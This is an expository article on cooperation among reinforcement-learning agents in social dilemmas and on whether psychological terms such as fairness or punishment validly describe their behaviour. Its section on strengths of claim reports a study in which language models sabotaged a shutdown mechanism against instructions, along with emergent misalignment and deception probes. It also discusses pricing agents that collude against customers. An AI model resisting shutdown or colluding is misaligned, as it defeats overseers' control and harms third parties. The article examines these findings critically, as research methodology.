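# Explaining cooperation among learning agents with concepts from social psychology

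## Learning agents, social dilemmas and psychological terms

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment, and what each program gains depends on what the others do. These programs sometimes share, take turns, retaliate or attack one another. Researchers describe this behaviour with terms made for people, such as reciprocity, fairness, reputation, conformity and aggression, which social psychologists had defined and studied long before. Some of these researchers want to build programs that cooperate, and others use the programs to model human groups. Both aims depend heavily on whether the human terms fit, which is hard to judge without knowing how the programs learn and in what situations.

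### Agents, rewards and the prisoner's dilemma

In this field, an agent is a program that chooses actions and adjusts its choices to gain more reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, and the environment's designer decides what earns it. The agent's policy is the rule it learns from experience for choosing actions based on what it observes.

The best-known situation in which two agents' interests conflict is the prisoner's dilemma. Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) retell the story behind its name in *Understanding Agent Cooperation*. Two suspects sit in separate cells, and each can go free by testifying against the other, but if both testify, both serve longer than if both had kept silent. In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) compared learning programs with human players in a version where each player either cooperates or defects,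 and the payoffs are points instead of prison terms. In each cell of the payoff table, the first number is the player's own payoff and the second is the other player's.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 48, 48 | 12, 50 |
| **Player defects** | 50, 12 | 25, 25 |

(The 48 is the highest of three rewards for mutual cooperation that they tried. The other two were 32 and 40.)

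If the other player cooperates, defecting scores 50 points and cooperating scores 48. If the other player defects, defecting scores 25 and cooperating scores 12. Defecting scores higher in both cases, so game theorists say that it dominates, and in a single round a player who wants only points has no reason to cooperate. Two such players get 25 each, while two cooperators would get 48 each. A social dilemma is any situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone does.

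The sums change when the same two players meet again and again, because a choice made now can affect what comes later. An agent weighs later rewards by a discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward once for every step of delay. What the agent tries to maximise is the expected value of

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With γ = 0.9, earning 48 in every round forever is worth 48/(1 − 0.9) = 480, and earning 25 forever is worth 250. If a partner answers any defection by defecting from then on, a player who defects earns 50 once and 25 in every later round, which is worth 50 + 0.9 × 250 = 275. Cooperation, worth 480, can therefore earn more than defection in the repeated game. Mutual defection is also stable, since nobody can earn more than 25 a round against a partner who always defects. Theory does not determine which of these outcomes two learners will reach.

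Kasberger and colleagues let the question be settled by Q-learning, one of the simplest learning methods in wide use. The agent keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for each combination of a state s and an action a. The entry is the agent's current estimate of the discounted total it will earn if it takes action a in state s and chooses the best-looking action from then on. If the state is simply what both players did in the previous round, there are four states and two actions, hence eight entries. After each round the agent corrects one of them:

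$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and α is the learning rate, which sets how much weight the agent gives to new experience relative to its old estimate.

One step with numbers shows what the rule does. Take γ = 0.9 and α = 0.15, both from the settings of Kasberger and colleagues, and some made-up table entries. After a round of mutual cooperation the agent's table holds 400 for cooperating and 380 for defecting, so it would normally cooperate. But Q-learners also explore: with a probability that shrinks over the course of training, they pick an action at random. This time the random pick is defection. The partner cooperates, the agent receives 50, and the game moves to the state "I defected, the partner cooperated", where the better of the two entries stands at 300. The entry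 for defecting becomes

$$0.85 \times 380 + 0.15 \times (50 + 0.9 \times 300) = 323 + 48 = 371.$$

The agent has just received the highest payoff in the game, but its estimated value of defection has gone down because the state that followed looks poor. Kasberger and colleagues repeated such steps until neither agent's policy had changed for 100 million rounds, or until a billion rounds had passed. The table has no entry for the partner's intentions or welfare. It includes only the partner's move in the last round and the partner's influence on the numbers that follow.

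### Cooperation as a course of action

In the prisoner's dilemma an agent cooperates by choosing one action. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, objected that real dilemmas stretch over time, and that cooperativeness is a property of policies and not of elementary actions. They moved the problem into Markov games. A Markov game consists of a set of states, a partial view of the state for each agent, a set of actions for each agent, a rule that turns the current state and everybody's actions into probabilities for the next state, and a separate reward function for each agent. Agent i tries to maximise the expected value of

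$$r_i(s_0, \vec a_0) + \gamma\, r_i(s_1, \vec a_1) + \gamma^2\, r_i(s_2, \vec a_2) + \dots$$

which is the same discounted sum as before, except that the reward now depends on $\vec a_t$, the actions of all agents at step t.

The Markov games in this research are mostly small two-dimensional worlds, like early video games. An agent can step, turn, stand still or fire some kind of beam, and none of these moves is cooperative in itself. A step to the left is part of a cooperative act if it leads to a river that needs cleaning, but part of a selfish one if it leads to the orchard. McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021) write in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* that such motor actions may "add up" to cooperation or defection. There are far too many possible views to store in a table, so agents use a neural network instead. Some still estimate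 Q-values with the network. Others use methods such as A3C and PPO, which adjust the policy directly and make an action more likely when what followed it was better than the agent had predicted.

It takes an experiment to show that a world of this kind is a social dilemma. Leibo and colleagues collect some policies that count as cooperating and some that count as defecting, let them play each other, and record the long-run payoffs. R is what each of two cooperators earns, P is what each of two defectors earns, T is what a defector earns against a cooperator, and S is what that cooperator earns. The game is a dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and if T > R (agents may defect out of greed) or P > S (they may defect out of fear), or both. The payoffs in the table above satisfy all five inequalities: 48 > 25, 48 > 12, 96 > 62, 50 > 48 and 25 > 12.

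Researchers still have to decide which policies count as cooperating. Since the behaviour comes in degrees, Leibo and colleagues chose a measure and set two thresholds on it, leaving policies that fell in between unclassified. In Gathering, one of their two games, they measured how often an agent fired a beam that removes its rival. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) extended the definition to larger groups and imposed the policies by restricting what agents could do. They made some agents free-riders by removing their ability to clean, and others cooperators by blocking them from picking apples where few were left.

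### Clean Up and Harvest

Hughes and colleagues carried out those interventions in two worlds, Clean Up and Harvest, which have since become standard tests. In both, five agents get a reward of 1 for each apple they eat and have no other source of reward. Each agent sees only a 15 × 15 window around itself. Each also has a fining beam, which subtracts 1 from the user's reward and 50 from the target's.

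In Clean Up, apples grow in an orchard, but they appear more slowly as waste builds up in a river elsewhere on the map, and past a certain level of waste none appear at all. Waste enters the river with probability 0.5 at each step until it covers 40 per cent of the water. Each episode begins just beyond the level at which apples stop appearing, so no agent can earn anything until one of them cleans the river. Cleaning itself earns nothing. Economists call this a public goods problem because one party makes a sacrifice for something that benefits everyone.

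In Harvest, apples regrow only near other apples. If at least three apples lie within two squares of an empty spot, the chance that an apple regrows there in a given step is 0.05, for an average wait of 20 steps. The chance falls to 0.02 with two apples (50 steps), 0.005 with one (200 steps) and zero with none. Once an agent eats the last apple in a patch, nothing regrows there for the rest of the 1,000-step episode. This is a commons problem, in which a resource is open to all and each party is tempted to take more than the resource can sustain. Agents cooperate in Harvest by limiting how much they take, whereas in Clean Up they cooperate by doing extra work.

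Agents that learn only from their own reward usually do badly in both worlds, and the learning rules make it fairly clear why. An agent that clears some waste from the river while exploring gets no reward at that moment. The apples grow later in another part of the map, and whichever agent is there eats them. With a discount factor of 0.99, the default in the experiments of Leibo and colleagues, an apple eaten 100 steps later is worth about 0.37 of an apple now, and in a group of five the cleaner can't expect to get most of the apples anyway. Meanwhile, an agent that stayed in the orchard has eaten, and its update makes staying more likely. In Harvest, eating the last apple of a patch gives an immediate reward of 1, while the whole group loses the apples the patch would still have grown over hundreds of steps, and if one agent leaves that last apple, a neighbour may eat it anyway.

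Hughes and colleagues separate two difficulties here. The first is collective action, since an agent that changes its behavior gains little unless others do the same. The second is temporal credit assignment, which means connecting an action with consequences that arrive much later. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) adds that each agent is part of every other agent's environment, so whenever one improves its policy, the environment changes for the rest. If an agent estimates the value of cleaning while two others are also cleaning, the estimate may be wrong by the time they have stopped.

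Consistent with this, the agents that Hughes and colleagues trained with apples as the only reward failed to find good outcomes for the group in either game. The problem persists with newer algorithms. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, report that plain PPO agents rarely clean in Clean Up. In their version of Harvest, agents that also gave weight to how the others were doing collected twice as much as the plain ones and ate their apples four times later on average. Researchers have also begun to test language models in these games. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSocialJax*, had teams of models play versions with hidden rules to discover. They found that fewer and fewer agents did the cleaning, and that every team in the Harvest variant eventually used up the apples.

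Self-interested learning does not have to end this way. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, derive conditions under which cooperation is stable among agents that care only for their own reward. One of their cases resembles a very small Harvest. Two agents can each pay a cost c to give the other a benefit, which is $b_A$ while the environment is in good condition and $b_B$, a smaller amount, while it is degraded. Any defection degrades the environment for the next step, and mutual cooperation restores it. Skipping one act of cooperation thus saves c now and loses $b_A - b_B$ one step later, so cooperating throughout is stable if

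$$\gamma > \frac{c}{b_A - b_B}.$$

With a cost of 1 and benefits of 4 and 2, a discount factor above 0.5 is enough for cooperation, even if the agents have no concern for each other. In Clean Up and Harvest, the damage takes much longer to affect whoever caused it and is spread among five agents, which is probably a large part of why self-interest seldom leads to cooperation there.

### Designed in or inferred

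Researchers in this area use psychological concepts in two ways. One is to write a concept into the agent before training starts. These designed-in concepts usually take the form of an intrinsic reward, a term that the designer adds to the reward from the environment. McKee and colleagues give the general form, $r = r_e + r_i$, where $r_e$ is the extrinsic reward (the apples) and $r_i$ the intrinsic one. Their $r_i$ represents a concern with reputation and lowers an agent's reward when it has cleaned less than the group average. Other designers have written in social value orientation, a measure from interdependence theory of how much weight a person gives to the outcomes of others.

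Alternatively, the researcher trains the agents, watches what they do and then applies a psychological word to their behaviour, which makes it an inferred concept. For example, Leibo and colleagues used "aggressiveness" to describe frequent firing of the beam. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) labelled a trained policy in Clean Up a "Cleaner" if it averaged at least 50 cleaning actions per episode and a "Free rider" if it did not. A study can combine both approaches, as this one did. One group of agents had an altruism and fairness term in their reward, another group was purely selfish, and the researchers labelled the policies of both after training.

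The routes support different conclusions, as work on fairness illustrates. Hughes and colleagues used a model of inequity aversion from behavioural economics as an intrinsic reward. In one version, an agent loses reward whenever its recent earnings exceed those of the others, in proportion to the average gap. At a weight of 0.05, an agent with recent earnings of 6 among four others with 2 each loses 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 at every step until the gap narrows. Cleaning the river narrows the gap because it lets the others eat. Groups of five such agents learned to keep the apples growing, with two of the five doing large amounts of cleaning. Agents without the term had failed to do this.

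The experiment shows that adding this penalty to this learning algorithm in this game leads agents to provide for the group. It does not show that fairness emerged among them, because the aversion to being ahead was in the reward function before training began. Hughes and colleagues don't claim that it emerged, and write that it "remains to be seen" whether inequity aversion could arise in agents by evolution. Evidence for that would have to start from agents rewarded only for apples and show that inequality itself, rather than something else such as a thin harvest, changes what they do. The experiment also doesn't show why people clean shared rivers, but at most that a motive of this kind would be enough.

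Building a concept into agents can still produce findings, because nobody knows in advance what agents will do with a given term. The reputation term of McKee and colleagues concerns only how much an agent cleans, but when the agents could tell one another apart, they came to take turns at the river, as did human groups playing the same game. The turn-taking counts as a finding because it was not built in, as the concern with reputation was. Sometimes the outcome does not fit the term's name well. Mohamed and colleagues gave agents in Clean Up a purely benevolent term, so that each gained when the others' average outcome rose. These groups produced the most food, about 1,530 apples, but the poorest agent earned nothing for the whole run and the two poorest did 96 per cent of the cleaning.

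When researchers infer a concept from agents' behavior, the danger is instead that the term they choose may not fit what they counted. A threshold on cleaning actions can't distinguish an agent that lives off the work of others from one that never learned what its cleaning beam does, and only the first is a free rider. In *SocialJax*, a suite of such games, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) count the tokens that agents receive from one another in a gift-giving game and interpret the number as willingness to trust. The count may reflect trust, but many other things could also raise it. Whether a measure captures what it is named after is a separate question, which psychologists call construct validity.

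Sustainable harvesting in Harvest has not always come from restraint. In an older version of the game, the beam removed its target from play for a while instead of fining it. *Gossip Agents* (2026) describes earlier work in which the agents first explored, then stripped the orchard until everyone's returns collapsed, and later reached a sustainable harvest. The apples lasted because the agents had learned to shoot each other out of the game, which left fewer of them to eat the apples. Someone who looked only at the apples in that last phase might credit the agents with restraint. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) reports a similar case in a prisoner's dilemma. Its Q-learners cooperated much of the time although defection was the dominant strategy, and they moved between defection and cooperation in cycles that look much like punishment followed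 by forgiveness. However, these agents kept no memory of past play, so they could not base a choice on what their partner had done before.

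## What evidence a psychological explanation needs

The memoryless Q-learners show that a resemblance to human conduct does not justify using a human word for an agent's behavior. Psychologists have a similar problem with people, since they can't observe fairness or aggressiveness directly either. In the 1950s they worked out what a researcher has to show before treating a test score or an action as a sign of such a property. Their standards apply to learning agents too, but researchers who study agents must also show that the agents are capable of having the property at all, which psychologists can usually assume about people.

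### Constructs and their measures

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". A person with the attribute will, with some probability, act in a certain way in a certain situation. Cheerfulness and latent hostility are constructs in this sense.

An operational definition avoids the inference by defining a concept as the result of a measurement. If hunger means the time since the last feeding, nobody can dispute how hungry an animal is. But a researcher who thinks of hunger as a need of the body's tissues will object, because two animals that ate at the same hour may have used very different amounts of energy since. The cut-off of 50 cleaning actions for a "Free rider" in Clean Up is also an operational definition, and it is beyond dispute as long as the term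 means only that count.

Construct validity, or how well a measure captures what it is named after, matters when a term is meant to describe more than a count. Cronbach and Meehl illustrate it with an imaginary test whose scores correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that neither helps to predict the other.) That correlation is enough to support a claim about sweating. But if the test's author claims that it measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it measures academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat over a failed exam too. More results are needed to choose between the two explanations. In the example, the scores also correlate .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the student is, and .55 with how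 far painful shocks disrupt the student's thinking. Anxiety would explain both results. Ambition is an unlikely explanation because the scores have almost no correlation with social class or career aims.

In this example, the meaning of "anxiety" depends on its connections with shocks, ratings, sweat and other constructs. Cronbach and Meehl call the full set of these connections a nomological network, and they argue that two researchers with different networks can't be convinced by the same evidence. If one researcher uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and the other includes repressed hostility, the second may accept a result as support for a test while the first concludes from it that the test has failed. Leibo and colleagues measured "aggressiveness" by firing rate, which comes close to open assault but gives no evidence of a wish to harm to a reader who takes the word to include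 one.

### Explanations that rename the behaviour

Suppose one agent fires its beam more often than the others, and an observer explains this by saying that the agent is aggressive. If the observer's only evidence of aggressiveness is the firing, the explanation is circular, since "aggressive" then means only that the agent fires often. Cronbach and Meehl made a similar complaint about authors in psychology who defended unvalidated tests with elaborate stories about what the scores meant, writing that "rationalization is not construct validation".

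An observer can test a label by using it to predict something other than the behaviour that suggested it. For example, an aggressive agent might also block other agents' paths in a game that has no beam, or keep firing on a map where firing gains it nothing. If either prediction fails, the observer may want to amend the theory, say to "aggressive only when armed". Cronbach and Meehl allow this on condition that the amended theory is tested on new data. Without that test, the observer could keep the label whatever the result.

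A label that only summarises behaviour can still be useful for modest predictions. If an agent cleaned nothing in twenty episodes, calling it a free-rider implies that it won't clean in the twenty-first, but doesn't explain why. By contrast, when a concept is designed into an agent, the designer can identify the term in the reward function without looking at the behaviour. Hughes and colleagues, for instance, could compare agents with and without the aversion to being ahead.

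### Convergent and discriminant evidence

The imaginary anxiety test was supported by high correlations where the theory predicted them and low ones where it did not. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, require both kinds of evidence. Convergent evidence is agreement between measures of one trait that use methods as different as possible. Discriminant evidence shows that a measure separates its trait from others. Anyone who proposes a new trait has in mind some ways it differs from other traits, and Campbell and Fiske want these distinctions checked at the outset. They ask researchers to measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and to put all the correlations in one table.

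A test of social intelligence from the 1930s fails this check badly. Three of its parts, on memory for names and faces, sense of humour and recognising mental states, correlated with one another at .30, .23 and .31, for an average of .28. Campbell and Fiske compared these parts with three parts of an ordinary test of mental alertness and found an average correlation of .33, even after leaving out pairs that used similar methods. The parts meant to measure social intelligence were thus slightly more closely related to general mental ability than to each other, so the data gave no reason to treat social intelligence as a separate trait.

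Another of their examples comes from animal research and is closer to the situation of agents in a game. An experimenter measured hunger and thirst in both an obstruction box and an activity wheel. Hunger in the wheel correlated .48 with hunger in the box, but .87 with thirst in the wheel. That is about as high as each wheel measure's correlation with itself when repeated (.83 for hunger and .92 for thirst). The wheel measurements therefore depended much more on the apparatus than on whether the animal was hungry or thirsty.

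A game may work as an apparatus in the same way. An agent that moves fast and rarely stands still will probably eat more apples, meet more agents and hit more of them with its beam, so a researcher who measures greed, sociability and aggressiveness in that one game may be measuring speed three times. To check, the researcher would train many agents, rank them on each trait in two or more games with different controls, and see whether the agents that are aggressive in one game are also aggressive in the others. But Campbell and Fiske note that a trait can be shown to be distinct only from the traits it is compared with. A measure of aggressiveness that is distinct from speed might still not be distinct from skill at aiming.

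Researchers have since applied these ideas to AI systems. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) apply construct validity to tests of language models, where a benchmark may be meant to measure an abstract quality such as "reasoning". The scoring guide in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) likewise covers whether a study distinguishes its construct from similar ones, for example strategic deception from a tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

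### The argument from analogy

When a researcher applies a human concept to an agent because of what the agent does, the reasoning usually has this form, even if nobody writes it out:

1. People who do X have trait T.
2. The agent does X.
3. What produces X in people also produces it in the agent.
4. So the agent has T.

Psychological explanations of people's behavior are often weaker than they look. Someone who pays to fine a free-rider may be angry, may want to deter others, or may be thinking of their reputation. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists have run the tests Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown even for people.

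The claim that an agent does X depends on how one describes X. For example, a game log can show that an agent fired at another agent that had not cleaned, but saying that it "punished a free-rider" already assumes part of the conclusion.

The argument then depends on the behavior having the same cause in people and in the agents. Without that condition, it would also show that the memoryless Q-learners forgive each other, since people who return to cooperation after a spell of defection have often forgiven someone. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) states the requirement in terms of measurement: a measure is valid only if the attribute exists and causes the scores. It adds that researchers can reasonably assume this for people but not for statistical models. Researchers who assume it for models anyway risk the jingle fallacy, which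 is treating two different things as the same because they have the same name.

Even in animals, similar behaviour can leave its cause uncertain for a long time. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, give the example of learned helplessness. Dogs that had received shocks they could not control later failed to escape from shocks they could have ended. For decades psychologists thought the dogs had learned to expect that nothing they did would make a difference. But passivity might instead be the default response to long-lasting shocks, which animals learn to suppress when they can end the shocks. Both theories predicted the same behaviour in every shock experiment until experimenters intervened in the brain. They silenced a region of the prefrontal cortex in rats while the rats turned a wheel to end their shocks. If helplessness comes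 from learning that one has no control, these rats should have coped well later, because they did have control. If control works by suppressing passivity through that region, they should have become passive. They were passive the next day, as the second theory predicted.

Schulz and Scheuber examined 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to a machine or produced a comparable state in one. Seven of these were about agents that learn by trial and error, like those in Clean Up. For each of the 43 studies, they checked whether the results matched one theory of the human process but not its rivals. None fully met this standard. Of the seven studies of trial-and-error agents, three had tested some predictions that could distinguish between theories, and four had tested none. One of the seven described the inaction of agents trapped among punishing outcomes as learned helplessness, but it compared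 them with agents of other designs rather than with identical agents that had never been trapped. One limitation of the audit is that a language model rated the studies, although a second model from another company placed 41 of the 43 in the same class. Also, some of the studies never claimed to model a human process, and the audit covered psychiatric terms, so it provides no direct evidence about reciprocity or fairness.

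The shared-cause premise could still hold for game-playing agents. Schulz and Scheuber suggest comparing people and machines at the level of computation, meaning the steps that turn inputs into behaviour, and an agent and a person could share those steps without sharing any biology. Agents are also better experimental subjects than people in one respect, since a researcher can copy a trained agent exactly, give the copy a different history and attribute any consistent difference between the two to that history.

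### Three strengths of claim

How much of this evidence a study needs depends on what it claims. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) discusses "anthropomorphic misalignment", its name for failures of AI systems that researchers describe in human terms, such as deception or self-preservation. It offers the most useful division of claims, into three kinds.

A behavioural claim is that a system shows a behaviour at a certain rate, under certain conditions and by a certain method of scoring. The claim needs a measurable definition of the behaviour, fixed before the data are collected, with a list of similar behaviours that do not count. It also needs enough runs to show how much the rate varies.

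A functional claim, as the term is used here, is about a behaviour's effect rather than its purpose. The researcher must show that the behaviour consistently has this effect when the setting changes in reasonable ways, which for a language model means new wordings, users and tasks.

A causal-mechanistic claim is about why a behaviour occurs. The cause may be a training signal, a feature of the input or something inside the network. To support such a claim, a researcher has to intervene on the suspected cause, predict what will change, and rule out simpler explanations that would predict the same change. Correlations alone are not enough. Gupta and colleagues give an example from work on language models that refuse harmful requests. Researchers found a pattern of internal activity that seemed to produce the refusals, and when they removed it, the models stopped refusing. The models' general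 abilities stayed about the same, so broad damage did not explain the change.

The three are not cumulative, since a study may identify a narrow cause without showing that the behaviour has any wider effect. But human vocabulary usually suggests a cause, and Gupta and colleagues find that readers often take a paper to be causal when its methods are behavioural. In one study, language models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism even when instructed to allow the shutdown, and the researchers interpreted this as self-preservation. A later investigation traced much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions and to the models' incentive to finish their task.

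Gupta and colleagues also ran experiments of their own, mostly on emergent misalignment. In this phenomenon, a language model that receives extra training on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, begins to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers usually measure it by having a second model, the judge, score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values, and they count coherent answers below 30 as misaligned. Gupta and colleagues took one fixed set of answers and varied only the judge and the treatment of scores exactly on the boundary. The misalignment rate ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent. For another model's answers, the rate was 26.9 per cent if a score of exactly 30 did not count and 42.0 per cent if it did. (These figures use the single score that the judge gave. Averaging over all the scores the judge considered likely gave 32.7 per cent for the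 second set under either rule.)

They then tested whether harmful training material is needed. After training on harmless statements of unpopular taste in art and music, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9 per cent) were misaligned. An earlier study had reported 4.0 per cent after training on deliberately bad code. A rate of a few per cent is therefore weak evidence that malicious content in particular changed the model.

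Another experiment tested two probes for deception. Probes are simple classifiers trained to detect a property in a network's internal activity. The test used honest text with surface features of lying, such as sarcasm, a game of "wrong answers only" and an actor's recital of a line. The probes classified at least 87 per cent of the examples in these three categories as deceptive. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, they lacked discriminant validity because they responded to falsehood or role-play rather than specifically to an intention to deceive.

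All of this work is on language models, and only part of it carries over to agents that learn a game from scratch. The unreliable judge is mostly not a problem, because the game keeps an exact record of every shot and every apple. Role-play isn't a problem either, because an agent that has only seen a grid of coloured squares can't be imitating stories about punishment, though a language model playing the same game could be. Arbitrary thresholds remain a problem, so a study that calls an agent a cleaner at 50 cleaning actions should also report what happens at 30 and at 70. The equivalent of testing a language model with new wordings is testing agents with new maps, new partners and fresh training runs from different random starting points. The lesson of the harmless training material also applies. If a designer adds a fairness term to the reward and behaviour improves, the comparison should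 include agents with an added term of similar size that has no social content. Interventions are easier in games than almost anywhere else, because the researcher controls the whole world as well as the agent.

### An agent fines a free-rider

An agent in Clean Up that has been working at the river might go to the orchard, find another agent that has eaten apples and cleaned nothing, and fire its fining beam at it. Descriptions of the game encourage readers to interpret this as punishment. *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), for example, calls the device a "punish beam" and says its purpose is to let agents punish free-riders.

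Some definitions label an act as punishment or disapproval without evidence of why the agent did it. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) defines punishment as reducing another individual's payoff, "potentially" in response to what that individual did. By that definition every hit is a punishment, even an accidental one. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) goes further and defines each shot as disapproval and each chance to shoot that an agent lets pass as approval. There was a good reason for this, since the agents needed a clear public signal to learn from, but the definition is not evidence that a shot expresses anything. In the present example, punishment means that an agent fires at another because the other has not contributed.

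The behavioural claim is that the agent fires selectively at free-riders. The researcher decides beforehand who counts as one, say any agent that has not cleaned in the last 100 steps, and then compares the share of opportunities on which the agent hits free-riders with the share for cleaners. Suppose that over some episodes the agent hits free-riders 40 times and cleaners 10 times, but free-riders, who spend their time in the orchard, are in range for 400 steps and cleaners for only 100. The agent fires on 10 per cent of its opportunities in both cases, so it does not discriminate, even though free-riders receive 80 per cent of the hits. Vinitsky and colleagues record these opportunities, which they call sanctioning opportunities, and that gives the right denominator for the comparison.

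At the functional level, the claim is that fines make free-riders contribute. A researcher can test this by running the same group with the fine set to zero and comparing how much the free-riders clean. The test should cover several maps and different partners, and it should record where fined agents go, because they may simply learn to stay away from the shooter. A fine that increases cleaning may still leave the group worse off. Each hit takes 1 point from the shooter and 50 from the target, so the cleaning that follows has to yield more than 51 apples' worth of points. None of this requires the shooter to intend a punishment. In an example from Vinitsky and colleagues, a driver sounds the horn to warn another driver of danger, and the other driver may still feel punished and drive differently.

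The causal claim is that the agent fires because the target has not cleaned. At least three other explanations could account for the same scene. The shot may be random, since learning agents explore and many trained policies keep some randomness. The agent may be clearing a competitor away from apples the agent is about to eat. Or firing may be a habit that earned reward during training and that the same sight still triggers, even though it no longer earns any. The table lists what each explanation predicts when the researcher changes one thing at a time in a trained agent's surroundings.

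| Change | Punishment | Random action | Clearing a competitor | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cleaner in the free-rider's place, with the same apples nearby | Less firing | No change | No change | Less firing only if free-riders were the trigger |
| Remove the apples around the free-rider | Firing continues | No change | Less firing | Less firing only if the apples were part of the trigger |
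| Make the free-rider clean for a while, then return it to the same spot | Less firing | No change | No change | Less firing only if the trigger disappears |
| Leave nobody in range | No firing | As much firing as before | No firing | Firing only if the trigger remains |

The researcher can also do the reverse of the third change by overriding a cleaner's policy so that it stops cleaning for a while.

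The possibility that agents fire the beam to clear away competitors deserves more attention than it usually gets. If a fine turns a free-rider into a cleaner, all five agents share the extra apples, but only the shooter gives something up to fire. An agent does better still if another agent does the fining, which economists call second-order free-riding. An agent that drives a rival from a patch of apples, however, can eat the whole patch itself. A self-interested learner therefore has more reason to learn to drive off rivals than to fine free-riders. In a related game about berries, *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (2020) notes that agents can learn to exclude others by zapping them when they come close. Agents in that game fired more when walls divided the map into four quarters and forced them to compete for local berries. This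 fits with clearing competitors, but the walls also made it harder to get out of range, and that alone could raise the number of shots.

Habit is the hardest explanation to exclude. Psychologists identify habits by outcome devaluation, which Schulz and Scheuber describe. After an animal or person has learned to do something for a reward, the experimenter makes the reward worthless. The subject then stops if it was acting for the sake of the reward, but continues if the action is a habit. In Clean Up, the researcher could stop fines from making free-riders clean. But an agent that has finished learning and keeps no memory of past steps will keep firing, because its policy directly maps what it sees to what it does. By this criterion its firing is a habit, even if fines became part of the policy only because they used to make free-riders clean. "Punishment" might then be an accurate description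 of the agent's training but not of its present conduct.

A researcher can also experiment on the training itself, by taking three identical copies of an agent that does not yet fire selectively and training each among different free-riders. The first group of free-riders can learn to clean. The second can learn to move away but not to clean, a restriction that Hughes and colleagues have already used. The third follows a fixed routine whatever happens to it. If selective firing develops only among free-riders that can learn to clean, the agent learned it because of the cleaning it produced. If it also develops among those that can only learn to move away, getting rivals out of the orchard is enough to explain it. If it develops even among those with a fixed routine, neither effect on the target is needed, and the researcher should look for another cause, perhaps in the reward function.

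The agents of Vinitsky and colleagues have such a cause by design. Their reward includes a motive to punish in line with the group, so they can be expected to fire at conduct the group disapproves of. They learn which conduct that is, and they recognise it partly by colour, because an agent's colour in these games changes with its recent behaviour. A researcher could give a hard-working cleaner a free-rider's colour and see whether the others fire at it. If they do, they are responding to a sign of free-riding rather than to the free-riding itself. People do this too, and Vinitsky and colleagues compare it to blaming a child with chocolate all over its face for taking a cookie, without having seen the theft.

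## Cooperation or a by-product of learning

Fines interest researchers mainly because they might keep a group cooperating. But "cooperation" has at least three meanings in this literature, and each needs different evidence.

In the weakest sense, a group cooperates if its members end up better off than if each had pursued its own advantage. Agents in Clean Up achieve this joint gain whenever the apples keep growing, whatever the cause. In a stronger sense, incentives must also sustain the outcome, so that any member that turned selfish would end up worse off because of how the others would respond. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a partner who answers one defection by defecting from then on creates such an incentive. The most demanding sense requires a shared intention. Two people carrying a sofa downstairs, for example, treat the job as something they are doing together, and if one stumbles,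 the other takes more of the weight.

In the "Imagined We" model, each agent reasons about what the group as a whole intends. According to work on this model, standard multi-agent learning lacks shared intentions. This is true of Q-learners, whose tables have no entry for anyone's intentions.

Agents can gain jointly without incentives to cooperate or a shared intention. Suppose two programs set prices for two shops that sell the same product, which costs each shop 1 per unit. In every period customers buy one unit from the cheaper shop, or half a unit from each if the prices are equal. Both shops charge 1.50, so each earns 0.25. Either could charge 1.41, take the whole market and earn 0.41, and the rival could not retaliate, because neither program keeps a record of past prices. They keep charging 1.50 only because each has a wrong estimate of what 1.41 would earn. Both shops gain, but neither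 has an incentive to hold its price, and neither program represents a common aim. Economists have trained agents that behave much like this, and they disagree about how many apparently cooperative pricing agents are of this kind.

### Collusion and high prices

Sellers also face a social dilemma. They all earn more if prices stay high, but each can gain for a while by undercutting the rest. Economists call it collusion when sellers cooperate to keep prices high, and their customers, who are outside the group, pay for it. Competition authorities worry that pricing software could learn to collude without any human agreement.

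Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether it could. They adopted the economist Joseph Harrington's definition, under which high prices count as collusion only if rewards and punishments give the firms a reason to charge them. In *Algorithmic collusion* (2023), the same team called collusion genuine if it meets this condition, and spurious if prices stay high only because the agents are missing a chance to earn more.

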